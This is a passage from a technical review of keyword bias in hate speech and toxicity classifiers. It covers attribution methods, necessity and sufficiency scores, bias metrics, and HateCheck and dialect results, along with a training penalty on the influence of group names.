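F is the model's output, i is one entry of the input vectors, and α moves the input from the baseline to the actual post. A word's score is the sum of the results for all the entries of its vector, and the scores of all the words add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the post and the baseline. The software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 steps. Most steps use vectors that lie between "nothing" and "Muslim" and belong to no word, so the classifier is again processing inputs unlike its training data.

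Integrated gradients and SHAP can disagree even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two quantities, evidence of a target and evidence of hostility. If the first is 1, the second is 3, and both have a baseline of 0, integrated gradients credits the whole score to the evidence of a target, while SHAP splits it equally between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues give this example in abstract form and say that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

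In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) found a similar disagreement in a toxicity classifier, a RoBERTa model they fine-tuned on 20,000 news comments. SHAP tended to credit a few explicit words, while integrated gradients spread the credit over more of the comment. In some false positives, SHAP traced the output to a single swear word or political term. A researcher who used only SHAP would therefore be more likely to conclude that the model had keyword bias than one who used only integrated gradients. The study is small, and Dhara and Sheth chose the examples by hand, so it doesn't show how often the methods disagree.

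*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem is more general. Its theorem covers any method whose scores add up to the total change in output and whose scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's scores. SHAP and integrated gradients qualify. If the model is moderately flexible, as neural networks easily are, such a method can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves, including whether it relies on a spurious feature. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible, so the scores may still be informative in a particular case. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out.

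Hase and colleagues' experiments support this advice. With the same computing budget, random search found more influential sets of words than integrated gradients on all five datasets in their main comparison. For ordinary models, LIME did better than random search on three of the five. However, search had an advantage in this comparison because it directly optimized the measure used in the test.

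### Averaging over contexts

Sampling-and-occlusion, from Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, estimates a word's effect regardless of the sentence it happens to be in. A language model rewrites the words around the keyword, and the method applies occlusion to each new version:

influence = (1/K) Σₖ [ s(context k with the word) − s(context k with the word blanked out) ]

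Jin and colleagues used K = 20 contexts and replaced ten neighboring words. On a BERT sentiment classifier, the method's phrase scores correlated at 0.66 with human sentiment ratings, compared with 0.41 for plain occlusion. This is evidence that the scores are plausible, but it doesn't show that they are faithful.

In neutral contexts, the method would give "Muslims" 0.2 in model A and 0.5 in model B, and so identify the biased model. But the language model learns from the classifier's training data and takes the keyword into account when it writes a context. If 60% of the contexts it writes around "Muslims" are attacks, the averages become:

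Model A: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38

Model B: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32

Model A now appears more dependent on the keyword, so a skewed dataset can distort the test as well as the classifier. The method also still uses blanks, so it has the problems described above. Kennedy and colleagues nevertheless used it in 2020 to find and reduce hate speech classifiers' reliance on group names.

### Necessity and sufficiency in six classifiers

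Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues avoid both problems in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022). They define necessity and sufficiency in terms of the classifier's output, whereas Joshi and colleagues define them in terms of the correct label. To measure a word's necessity, they replace random sets of words that include it and record how often the output stops being "hateful". To measure its sufficiency, they keep the word, replace random sets of other words, and record how often the output stays "hateful".

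A version of GPT-2 fills the gaps with phrases of one to seven tokens. It was trained only on posts labeled neutral, because a model trained on all the posts might generate an attack when given a group's name. Each word gets about 100 variations. One variation on "I hate [group]" was "This is a subreddit I hate." Readers can inspect the sentences to judge whether the test is reasonable, although the sentences vary in quality and tend to get worse as the number of gaps rises.

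For a BERT classifier trained on hate labels from the Founta dataset, the words in "These women disgust me so much" and "These Muslims disgust me so much" had very different necessity and sufficiency scores. In the first sentence, "women" had a necessity of 0.99 and a sufficiency of 0.30, and "disgust" had a necessity of 0.96 and a sufficiency of 0.37, so the output depended on both words. In the second, "Muslims" had a necessity and a sufficiency of 1, while "disgust" had a necessity of only 0.20, so the group's name determined the output almost by itself.

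Balkır and colleagues repeated this on explicitly hateful HateCheck sentences with six BERT classifiers. For each of three datasets, they trained one classifier on hate labels and one on broader abuse labels. For each classifier, the table compares the average scores for each group name with the share of neutral or positive HateCheck sentences about that group that the classifier flagged.

| Training data | Sufficiency, "women" | Harmless flagged, women | Sufficiency, "Muslims" | SHAP, "Muslims" | Harmless flagged, Muslims |
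|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 0.75 | 96% |

Five of the six classifiers flagged at least 78% of the harmless sentences about Muslims, and sufficiency was high in the same five. SHAP gave "Muslims" nearly the same score in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), although the first flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the second 22%. LIME did worse, giving "Muslims" a score slightly below zero in the Davidson hate classifier, which also flagged 78%.

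Sufficiency and false positives match partly because the two tests are similar. Keeping "Muslims" while replacing the other words with neutral text is almost the same test as giving the classifier a neutral sentence about Muslims. The match is therefore weak evidence for a new theory of explanation, but the similarity also means that sufficiency directly measures keyword bias.

A classifier can depend too little on who is under attack as well as too much. For the Founta abuse classifier, the necessity of the group names was only 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims". This classifier also flagged 37% of sentences that abuse objects, such as one about hating cauliflower. The Vidgen hate classifier, with necessities of 0.96 and 0.97, flagged none of them. The study covers only two groups and one type of model, and each classifier's scores come only from the hateful sentences that it labeled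 correctly.

### Shortcuts that survive a rewrite

Keywords still influence BERT and RoBERTa in more recent tests. In UNMASK (August 2026), the automated search for shortcuts described earlier, Ravuru and Srivastava started with 1,695 patterns that GPT-4o proposed for the CivilComments toxicity dataset. Removing duplicates and faulty programs left 223. They kept a pattern only if it was associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, with the odds of that label at least 1.5 times as high when the pattern was present. They then used the ten highest-scoring patterns to test the classifiers. Ten was a fixed limit, so it doesn't indicate how many shortcuts the classifiers had learned.

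A ranking of single words by PMI would have missed the patterns with identity terms, since its top ten consisted entirely of insults.

Ravuru and Srivastava first tested each pattern on comments that contained it but whose correct label was the opposite of the one it suggested. A pattern passed if the model chose the suggested label more often for these comments than for comments without the pattern, and all ten passed. This is evidence that the patterns influence the model in the cases that matter most for keyword bias, but harmless comments about race or religion may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

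The rewriting test addresses that objection by comparing each comment with a version rewritten to remove the pattern. A program confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second LLM checked that the meaning had stayed the same. Removing the patterns with identity terms lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points on average, and RoBERTa's by nearly as much. For BERT, removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 67 points, and removing frequent uses of "you" lowered it by 40.

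These figures are upper limits for each pattern, because the rewriting also removed other patterns in the same comment. When the rewriting removed one pattern at a time, only interjections fell short of statistical significance in BERT (p = 0.068).

The strength of this evidence depends on the rewrites. A human reviewer judged that 49 of 50 rewritten comments kept their original label, but the reviewer checked only five per pattern, and a comment can become milder without losing its label. That is most likely for insults, because rudeness is part of what "toxic" means, so a fall of 67 points is not clearly a mistake. Milder wording is a weaker explanation for the drops on identity terms, since a comment can be toxic without targeting a protected group. But drops this large are possible only if many of the comments scored high to begin with, so the rewriting test, like occlusion in an attack,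 mostly measures what happens when a group's name is removed from a comment that the model scores as toxic.

A control experiment on film reviews suggests that the procedure does not find keyword reliance everywhere. Words such as "terrible" strongly predicted the label, but removing them while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's output by less than one point on average. None of the 13 patterns tested passed the test for reliance. The classifier had learned to recognize the same opinion in other words, apparently to a greater extent than the toxicity classifiers had.

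### Profanity in open language models

LLMs can classify posts from a written instruction, without learning the task from labeled posts. Ye, Song and colleagues reported in *Profanity as a cue*, presented at the March 2026 meeting of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing, that swear words still affect these models. They tested Perspective API, Llama Guard 3 and four general-purpose open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They sorted HateCheck's English sentences by whether each was hateful and whether it contained profanity, then edited the sentences in three ways.

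Masking the profanity made every system worse at recognizing hateful sentences, with the largest decline in Perspective. It also made the systems much better at recognizing harmless sentences, often bringing accuracy close to 100%. This improvement is clearer evidence of bias than the decline. "The fucking train is late again" is harmless with or without the swear word, so the word should not affect how the sentence is classified. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that masking a hateful sentence sometimes removes the hateful part too, in which case the classification should change.

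Replacing the profanity with the tag "profanity" caused much smaller drops on hateful sentences. The models therefore seem to react to swearing, regardless of which word is used.

Adding a general swear word to the end of a sentence had little effect on the LLMs when the sentence was already hateful, but sharply reduced their accuracy when the sentence was harmless. Similarly, the keyword affects model B most when nothing else in the sentence is hostile.

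Larger models were more sensitive to added profanity. But only the two Qwen 3 models allow a size comparison within one family, so differences in training could explain part of the trend. GPT-6 Sol's near-perfect score on HateCheck, which includes harmless swearing, also suggests that the trend does not extend to much larger models.

Ye and colleagues also used REACT, a dataset of posts in several languages about groups such as Russian speakers in Ukraine and LGBTQ people. The table shows average accuracy when the prompt contained no examples. In the last column, the models had to explain their reasoning before answering.

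| System | Hateful, no profanity | Hateful, with profanity | Harmless, with profanity | Harmless, with profanity, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.95 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.77 | – |

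Every system recognized hateful posts more often when they contained profanity, and all scored at least 0.97 on harmless posts without it. But the columns contain different posts, so profanity may not explain the whole difference. Pairs of annotators agreed on 86% of the harmless posts with profanity and 96% of those without it, so people also found the posts with profanity harder to classify.

Step-by-step reasoning made the two smaller models worse on harmless profanity and the two larger ones better. Results on HateCheck were similarly mixed. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it had the models check for profanity before deciding whether the text was hateful. Having them first identify who was under attack might have had a different effect.

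Ye and colleagues describe Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained specifically for moderation, as more robust than the other systems. On HateCheck it was the most accurate on harmless sentences with profanity, whether the profanity was original or added. But when they ranked ten combinations of system and prompt by how much an edit changed accuracy, Llama Guard 3 came near the middle both for masking profanity in hateful sentences and for adding it to harmless ones. On REACT, which consists of real posts in other languages, it tied for the lowest accuracy on harmless posts with profanity.

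## The errors that keyword bias produces

Keyword bias produces two kinds of errors. The classifier flags harmless posts when keywords push their scores over the threshold, and it misses hateful posts when their scores stay below the threshold because they contain no keywords. Researchers have measured both errors, but each can also have causes unrelated to keywords. A keyword can also raise a score without causing an error. If "Muslim" moves a harmless post from 0.1 to 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the classifier still doesn't flag the post.

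### Error rates and rankings

One way to measure bias is to compare the false positive rate (FPR, among harmless posts) and the false negative rate (FNR, among hateful posts) across groups of posts. Dixon and colleagues added up the gaps between each identity term's rate and the overall rate. Nascimento, Cavalcanti and Da Costa-Abreu (2024), in *Gender bias detection on hate speech classification*, average the gaps instead, which keeps the result between 0 and 1:

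FPED = (1/|T|) Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FNED = (1/|T|) Σₜ |FNR − FNRₜ|

Here T is the set of terms, and FPRₜ and FNRₜ are the rates for posts that contain term t. Both measures are 0 if the classifier makes each error equally often for every term.

Both also change with the threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced three measures that do not. Each divides the test posts into a group, such as comments that mention gay people, and a background of all other posts. All three are AUCs, but they differ in whether the hateful and harmless posts come from the group or the background.

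| Measure | Hateful post from | Harmless post from | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | The classifier confuses hateful and harmless posts within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the background | the group | Harmless posts in the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the group | the background | Hateful posts in the group score too low, so false negatives are likely |

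The group can also be all posts that contain a keyword. Suppose a classifier gives eight posts these invented scores:

| | Hateful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| With a keyword | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.40 |
| Without a keyword | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.10 |

Among the posts with a keyword, both hateful posts score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1, because the hateful posts with a keyword (0.95 and 0.80) score higher than the harmless posts without one (0.20 and 0.10). The BPSN AUC compares the hateful posts without a keyword (0.60 and 0.30) with the harmless posts that have one (0.70 and 0.40). Only one of the four pairs is in the right order (0.60 above 0.40), so the BPSN AUC is 0.25. The ordinary AUC for all eight posts is 0.81, which barely reveals the problem.

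No threshold here removes both kinds of error. At 0.25, the classifier flags both harmless posts that contain a keyword and misses no hateful posts, so FPED is 0.5 and FNED is 0. At 0.75, it flags neither harmless post but misses both hateful posts without a keyword, so FPED is 0 and FNED is 0.5. At 0.5, it makes one error of each kind, and both measures are 0.25. Reporting only FPED could therefore make the same classifier look very biased or unbiased, depending on the threshold.

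Borkan and colleagues also wanted to detect shifts too small to put posts in the wrong order. Their positive average equality gap is ½ minus the probability that a hateful background post scores higher than a hateful post in the group. The negative gap is the same measure for harmless posts. Both are 0 when posts in the group and the background score alike, and both are 0.5 in the example above. In one of their simulations, the gaps were 0.42 although the BPSN AUC was 0.99. With slurs, a positive gap is not necessarily a fault, since a slur is real evidence of hate.

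They applied these measures to two versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier, using Dixon and colleagues' template sentences. For "homosexual", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It separated toxic sentences with the word from harmless ones almost perfectly, but it scored the harmless ones higher than toxic sentences without the word more often than not. Jigsaw added harmless training texts for a later version, which had a BPSN AUC of 0.91. For "gay", the BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84, but the negative gap fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. In the later version, a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher than one without it about 97% of the time.

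### Test sets that share the skew

The reliability of these measures depends on the posts used to calculate them. Suppose a test set comes from the same search as the training data, and 95 of its 100 posts with a certain identity term are hateful. A classifier that flags every post with the term is right 95 times. Its false positive rate for the term is 100%, but that figure is calculated from only five posts, which may not resemble harmless uses of the term elsewhere.

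Nascimento and colleagues argue that researchers should not use the original test set to measure bias. They built a separate one in which every sentence occurs with each of 24 gendered terms, such as "woman", "wife" and "grandfather". It contains 10,728 sentences, of which 7,776 are hateful. Any difference in results between terms must come from the classifier, because the rest of the sentence is identical.

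Researchers combined six ways of turning text into numeric features with six types of classifier. One combination, gradient-boosted decision trees with word counts, was trained on the Waseem and Hovy dataset and had an AUC of 0.832 on test posts from the same dataset. On the balanced sentences, its average subgroup AUC was 0.500, the same as guessing. On another dataset, HatEval, some of the features that produced the most bias also gave the best scores on the original test set, which suggests that the bias raised those scores.

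The same decision trees had an FPED and FNED of 0.000. A classifier that gives every sentence the same answer treats all terms equally, so a low error gap means little unless the classifier can also do the task. Subgroup AUC was between 0.480 and 0.572 for every combination tested, which is close to chance and weakens the study's finding that BERT and RoBERTa usually produced smaller gaps than word counts. The researchers used BERT and RoBERTa only to extract features, without fine-tuning them. They also removed stopwords, and standard stopword lists include "not", so "We should not let women suffer" may have lost the word that makes it harmless.

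### From the dataset to both errors

Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, traced keywords from dataset construction to the errors of a fine-tuned BERT. They used lexicons of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words, so their keywords do not include identity terms. They classed the posts from three datasets as abusive, offensive or normal, counting hate speech as abusive. The percentages below come from their counts.

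| Dataset | All posts with a keyword | Abusive posts without one | Normal posts with one | Association between keyword and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 15% | 74% | 6% | 0.36 |
| Davidson | 99% | 2% | 96% | 0.16 |
| Founta | 32% | 46% | 8% | 0.76 |

Yin and Zubiaga distinguish how often keywords occur in a dataset from how strongly they predict the label. They measured predictive strength with the chi-squared statistic, which grows with dataset size. To correct for this, the last column gives Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1 and is calculated by dividing the statistic by the number of posts and taking the square root. The correction doesn't change the order of the datasets. Davidson has by far the most keywords but the weakest association, because nearly all its normal posts contain keywords too.

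They trace the frequency of keywords to how researchers found the posts, and the strength of the association between keywords and labels partly to how annotators labeled the posts. Davidson's annotators were told not to judge words in isolation. Founta's annotators began with very brief definitions and labeled as hateful a tweet that used a reclaimed [slur] in friendly advice. Davidson's annotators labeled similar tweets as offensive rather than hateful.

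On all three datasets, BERT tended to label abusive posts without keywords as normal, and it sometimes labeled normal posts with keywords as offensive. The second error was much rarer when Yin and Zubiaga trained BERT on Davidson, which has thousands of normal posts with keywords to learn from, and most common with Founta, where the association between keywords and abuse is strongest. Overall, BERT was much more likely to miss abuse without keywords than to flag normal posts with them. However, the miss rate on Davidson is very uncertain because the dataset contains only 22 abusive posts without a keyword.

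Keywords also seem to contribute to poor transfer. BERT's macro-F1 over the three classes was 0.634 to 0.752 on the dataset it was trained on and 0.466 to 0.633 on the others. Transfer was worst between AbuseEval and Davidson, which differ most in how many posts contain keywords. But they also differ in what counts as abuse, since Davidson's label covers only hate speech. Training on the other two datasets together raised the score on AbuseEval from 0.544 to 0.571, but the score on Davidson was 0.577, slightly below the 0.582 from the better single dataset.

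The overall scores also obscured differences in the errors. Models trained on Davidson or Founta did fairly well on the other dataset because both contain many posts with keywords. Training on AbuseEval prepared models better for abuse without keywords, but such posts were too rare in the other two datasets to affect the average much. The three datasets also differ in size, definition and sampling, so the study can't isolate the effect of keywords on transfer. The pattern of errors within each dataset is stronger evidence of keyword bias.

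### HateCheck's 29 tests

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), which several of the studies above use as a test set, has separate tests for different situations in which a keyword might mislead a classifier. The researchers chose these situations by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organizations that work against online hate. They wrote 18 tests of hateful content and 11 of harmless content that resembles it. For example, "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". Five annotators judged each sentence, and the researchers discarded sentences if fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with others from the same templates. This left 3,728 sentences, 2,563 of them hateful.

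Two BERT models were fine-tuned to separate hate speech from everything else, one on the Davidson dataset and the other on Founta. They had almost the same macro-F1 on their own test sets, 0.708 and 0.703. On HateCheck, the Davidson model correctly classified about 76% of the hateful sentences but only 36% of the harmless ones, and the Founta model about 66% and 49%. The table shows the percentage of sentences that each model flagged in some of the tests.

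| Test | Example | Hateful? | Flagged, Davidson BERT | Flagged, Founta BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate | "I hate [group]" | Yes | 89 | 91 |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die" | No | 87 | 88 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | No | 73 | 67 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting" | No | 71 | 70 |
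| Neutral identity term | "I live with two [group]" | No | 79 | 41 |
| Hateful slur | "You are just a [slur] to me" | Yes | 60 | 41 |
| Reclaimed slur | "I'm the freshest [slur] in the room" | No | 60 | 67 |
| Harmless swearing | "Shit, I forgot my keys" | No | 1 | 0 |
| Abuse of an individual | "You make me sick" | No | 72 | 45 |
| Implicit derogation | "[group] belong in a zoo" | Yes | 71 | 61 |

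Both models flagged negated hate about as often as explicit hate, although "no" or "not" reverses the meaning. They also flagged most counter-speech, so a platform that used them to moderate posts would have removed many replies from people defending the group under attack.

The Davidson model flagged hateful and reclaimed slurs equally often, and the Founta model flagged reclaimed slurs more often than hateful ones. The results fit a keyword rule better when broken down by slur. The verdict depended heavily on the slur and the model's training dataset, and for some slurs a model gave the same verdict on every reclaimed use. The Davidson model wrongly flagged all 32 sentences with two reclaimed homophobic slurs, but only 2 of 19 with a reclaimed variant of the slur against Black people. The Founta model flagged all 19.

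Swear words did not cause this problem. The Davidson dataset contains many profane tweets labeled as not hateful, which may be why BERT learned not to treat swear words as a sign of hate. The same model can therefore have a strong bias for one type of keyword and none for another.

A classifier's average accuracy for a group can hide the fact that it flags nearly every sentence about that group, or almost none. HateCheck contains 421 sentences that are repeated for each group with only the group's name changed. According to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), which uses them to test language models, 325 are hateful and 96 are harmless. Flagging every sentence would therefore give an accuracy of 77%, and flagging none would give 23%. The Davidson model's accuracy was 72% for Muslims, lower than if it had flagged every sentence. For women it was 35%, so the model missed most of the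 hate against them.

Röttger and colleagues point out that their tests reveal weaknesses but give only indirect evidence of what causes them. The two models share an architecture, so their differences must come largely from the training data. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) provides further evidence that training data matters. Over four rounds, annotators wrote posts to fool the current model, and models trained on later rounds did better on HateCheck. Paschalides and colleagues' DistilBERT had a macro-F1 on HateCheck that ranged from 0.273 to 0.845 depending on its training set.

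A model that passes HateCheck's tests may still perform poorly on real posts. In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) fine-tuned models on some of the tests. The models' accuracy rose on the held-out tests, but their performance on ordinary hate speech data fell.

### Newer results on the same tests

By 2025, some of these weaknesses had declined more than others. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports error rates for three language models that classified HateCheck sentences from written instructions, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. Llama 3 was wrong on 8% of neutral sentences with identity terms and 37% of negated hate, far less often than the Davidson BERT. But it was wrong on 94% of counter-speech that quoted hate, while Flan-T5 was wrong on 85% and Mistral on 77%.

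The best commercial models have since largely solved the English tests. GPT-6 Sol's score corresponds to roughly 80 errors in 3,728 sentences. Other languages are harder. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the tests to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and native speakers checked the translations. The models it tested still performed poorly on counter-speech and implicit hate, and worst on slang.

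On real posts, fine-tuned models also make errors that HateCheck's swearing test would not predict. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that supervised classifiers and Perspective had low precision on tweets in several languages, mainly because of profane or aggressive tweets that attacked no protected group. These made up an average of 38% of the tweets with the highest 0.5% of hate scores. The swearing in HateCheck is mostly about lost keys and bad days, while these tweets are probably closer to its sentences that abuse individuals, which both BERT models often flagged. The two results are therefore compatible, and swear words may matter less than the aggression that accompanies them.

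### Implicit hate and sarcasm

HateCheck's test of implicit derogation still names a group in every sentence, and "belong in a zoo" is not very subtle. Sarcasm is a harder test of whether a classifier can recognize contempt without hostile words. For example, a Turkish forum entry under a title about Syrians "invading" a beach sarcastically calls them brothers who are tired after a war and deserve to enjoy the sea.

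This entry comes from the test set in *SarcasTraps* (Metin and Keküllüoğlu, 2026), which contains 479 entries that three annotators labeled for both hate and sarcasm. Of these, 154 are hateful but not sarcastic, 94 are hateful and sarcastic, 107 are sarcastic but harmless, and 124 are neither. Metin and Keküllüoğlu fine-tuned BERTurk (a Turkish BERT) and XLM-R on each of two existing Turkish datasets, called SU-HS and Mayda here. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds and averaged the results. They also gave the entries to two language models without training them. The table shows the percentage of entries flagged. The figures for harmless entries are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

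| Model | Hateful, plain | Hateful, sarcastic | Harmless, plain | Harmless, sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTurk, SU-HS | 79 | 37 | 15 | 14 |
| BERTurk, Mayda | 82 | 40 | 20 | 23 |
| XLM-R, SU-HS | 68 | 29 | 9 | 9 |
| XLM-R, Mayda | 66 | 32 | 14 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 | 82 | 26 | 55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98 | 76 | 42 | 60 |

All four fine-tuned combinations missed most of the sarcastic hate. They did much better on plain hate from the same forum, so the change of source can't explain this. An unlucky training run can't explain it either, because all 20 trained models missed the same 23 hateful entries.

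The language models caught far more sarcastic hate, but they also flagged more than half of the harmless sarcasm, which was often political criticism. GPT-4.1 flagged plain hateful entries 73 percentage points more often than plain harmless ones. For sarcastic entries the difference was 27 points, compared with 23 for the best fine-tuned model. GPT-4.1's higher recall on sarcasm therefore came mostly from flagging more entries overall, not from distinguishing hateful sarcasm from harmless sarcasm much better. Both language models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

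Metin and Keküllüoğlu did not count keywords, so we don't know whether the fine-tuned models missed these entries because the entries lacked keywords. That explanation is plausible, since mock praise and apparent approval recur among the misses and contain few hostile words. However, the classifiers saw only the title and the entry, and sometimes only one sentence of a longer entry. Metin and Keküllüoğlu leave open whether seeing the rest of the discussion would have helped.

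### Dialect

Keyword bias can affect people because of how they write, not only what they write about. In African American English, a form of one [slur] is commonly used as a friendly or neutral word. Annotators unfamiliar with this usage may label it as abuse, and classifiers may misclassify it too. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and others among the evidence that annotators' biases enter hate speech datasets.

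Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets. With all five, the classifiers labeled tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. The classifiers did not necessarily make more errors on African American English, because the two sets of tweets might differ in how abusive they are. However, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that annotators' judgments of toxicity correlate strongly with signs of African American English, and that classifiers trained on these judgments have a high false positive rate for the dialect. Iftimie and Zinn (2020), in *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, studied the same disparity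 in a Transformer.

However, spelling and grammar also distinguish African American English, and a classifier could associate them with abuse even in tweets without slurs or swear words. To attribute the disparity to keywords, researchers would have to show that it disappears among tweets that contain the same keywords, or none.

Research on reward models, which score the answers of language models during training, suggests that vocabulary is not the whole explanation. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that these models matched human preferences 4% less often for texts in African American Language than for texts in White Mainstream English. The models also often gave the mainstream version a higher score when both versions expressed the same content. Reward models do not detect hate speech, so this shows only that a bias against the dialect can arise without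 hate speech labels.

### Other causes of the same errors

When a classifier misjudges a post that contains a keyword, something other than the keyword may have caused the error. The Davidson BERT flagged 87% of HateCheck's negated hate, but in "No Muslim deserves to die" it may have reacted to "Muslim", to "deserves to die", or to both. It also flagged 72% of the sentences that abuse an individual, such as "You make me sick", which name no group. Replacing one word at a time would show which words cause the errors.

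Some errors come from differing definitions of what a classifier should flag. HateCheck labels "You make me sick" as not hateful because it doesn't attack a protected group, but a dataset of abusive language would probably label it abusive.

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. *Tackling Racial Bias in Automated Online Hate Detection* (2021) examined users whom annotators had labeled hateful but a classifier had not, based on their tweets and their connections to other users. These misses fell into three groups: hate against uncommon targets, hate that was not explicit, and annotation errors. A third of the annotation errors concerned African American users, some of whom had used a reclaimed [slur] in passing. In these cases the classifier was right, and the annotators had apparently relied on the keyword. A bias measure that treats their labels as correct would count the classifier's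 correct decisions as false negatives.

Missed hate speech is especially hard to attribute to keyword bias. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent hateful messages through AutoMod, the moderation tool of the streaming platform Twitch. On some datasets it let through up to 94% of them, but when the researchers added slurs to these messages, it removed every one. They conclude that AutoMod relies on slurs. It clearly responds to them, but so would a classifier without keyword bias that was poor at recognizing indirect contempt, because a slur makes the contempt explicit. A better test would use the same slurs in harmless messages that quote or condemn them, which a correct classifier should still allow.

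## What happens when the reliance is reduced

If reliance on keywords causes errors, weakening that reliance should reduce the errors. Researchers have tried this by changing the loss the model minimizes in training or the posts it trains on. Most of them wanted a practical remedy, but each attempt also tests whether the reliance causes the errors.

A drop in false positives does not by itself show that a model has learned to use context. Suppose a classifier gives two hateful posts that contain "Muslim" scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones 0.7 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flags one harmless post. If a remedy lowers the score of every post with "Muslim" by 0.3, the false positive disappears, but the classifier now misses the second hateful post. The subgroup AUC, which compares only posts that contain the term, is 0.75 before and after, because the order of the posts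 hasn't changed. Since lowering all these scores equally can't raise the subgroup AUC, a higher value means that the model is better at telling hateful from harmless uses of the word. The BPSN AUC, which compares harmless posts that contain the term with hateful posts that don't, can rise just because posts with the term score lower.

### A penalty on listed group names

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, made the influence of group names part of the training loss. They first trained a logistic regression on word counts from the Gab Hate Corpus and picked 25 group names from its highest-weighted words, including "muslim", "black" and "homosexual". They then fine-tuned BERT with this loss:

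L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

L′ is the usual cross-entropy loss, and the sum covers the listed names w that occur in the post. φ(w) is the name's sampling-and-occlusion score, in log-odds of "hateful", and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.1, a name with a score of 2 adds 0.4 to the loss, while a name with a score of 0.5 adds 0.025. Training therefore penalizes the most influential names most, and the model has to rely on other evidence in the post.

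Even a perfect classifier would incur this penalty, because a group's name should raise the score of an attack. If the name adds 4 to the log-odds in a quarter of the sampled contexts and nothing in the rest, φ is 1. The penalty discourages the classifier's correct uses of the name along with its incorrect ones, and the choice of α has to balance the two.

Kennedy and colleagues tested the models on 1,586 Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles that mentioned the listed names. They assumed the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations, so they counted every flag as a false positive. They repeated the experiment with sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, using 10 names and 5,000 articles. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

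| Training method | F1, Gab | Articles flagged (Gab model) | F1, Stormfront | Articles flagged (Stormfront model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 22.2% | 55.4 | 7.7% |
| Listed names deleted from all texts | 63.4 | 10.2% | 54.6 | 7.5% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 55.6 | 6.1% |
| Penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 9.9% | 55.0 | 4.6% |

On the Gab data, the stronger penalty more than halved the false positives with the same architecture and training posts. This is good evidence that the names had caused many of these errors. However, the model with the fewest false positives did not have the best F1, and the penalized models' F1 scores differed from ordinary BERT's by no more than the usual variation between runs.

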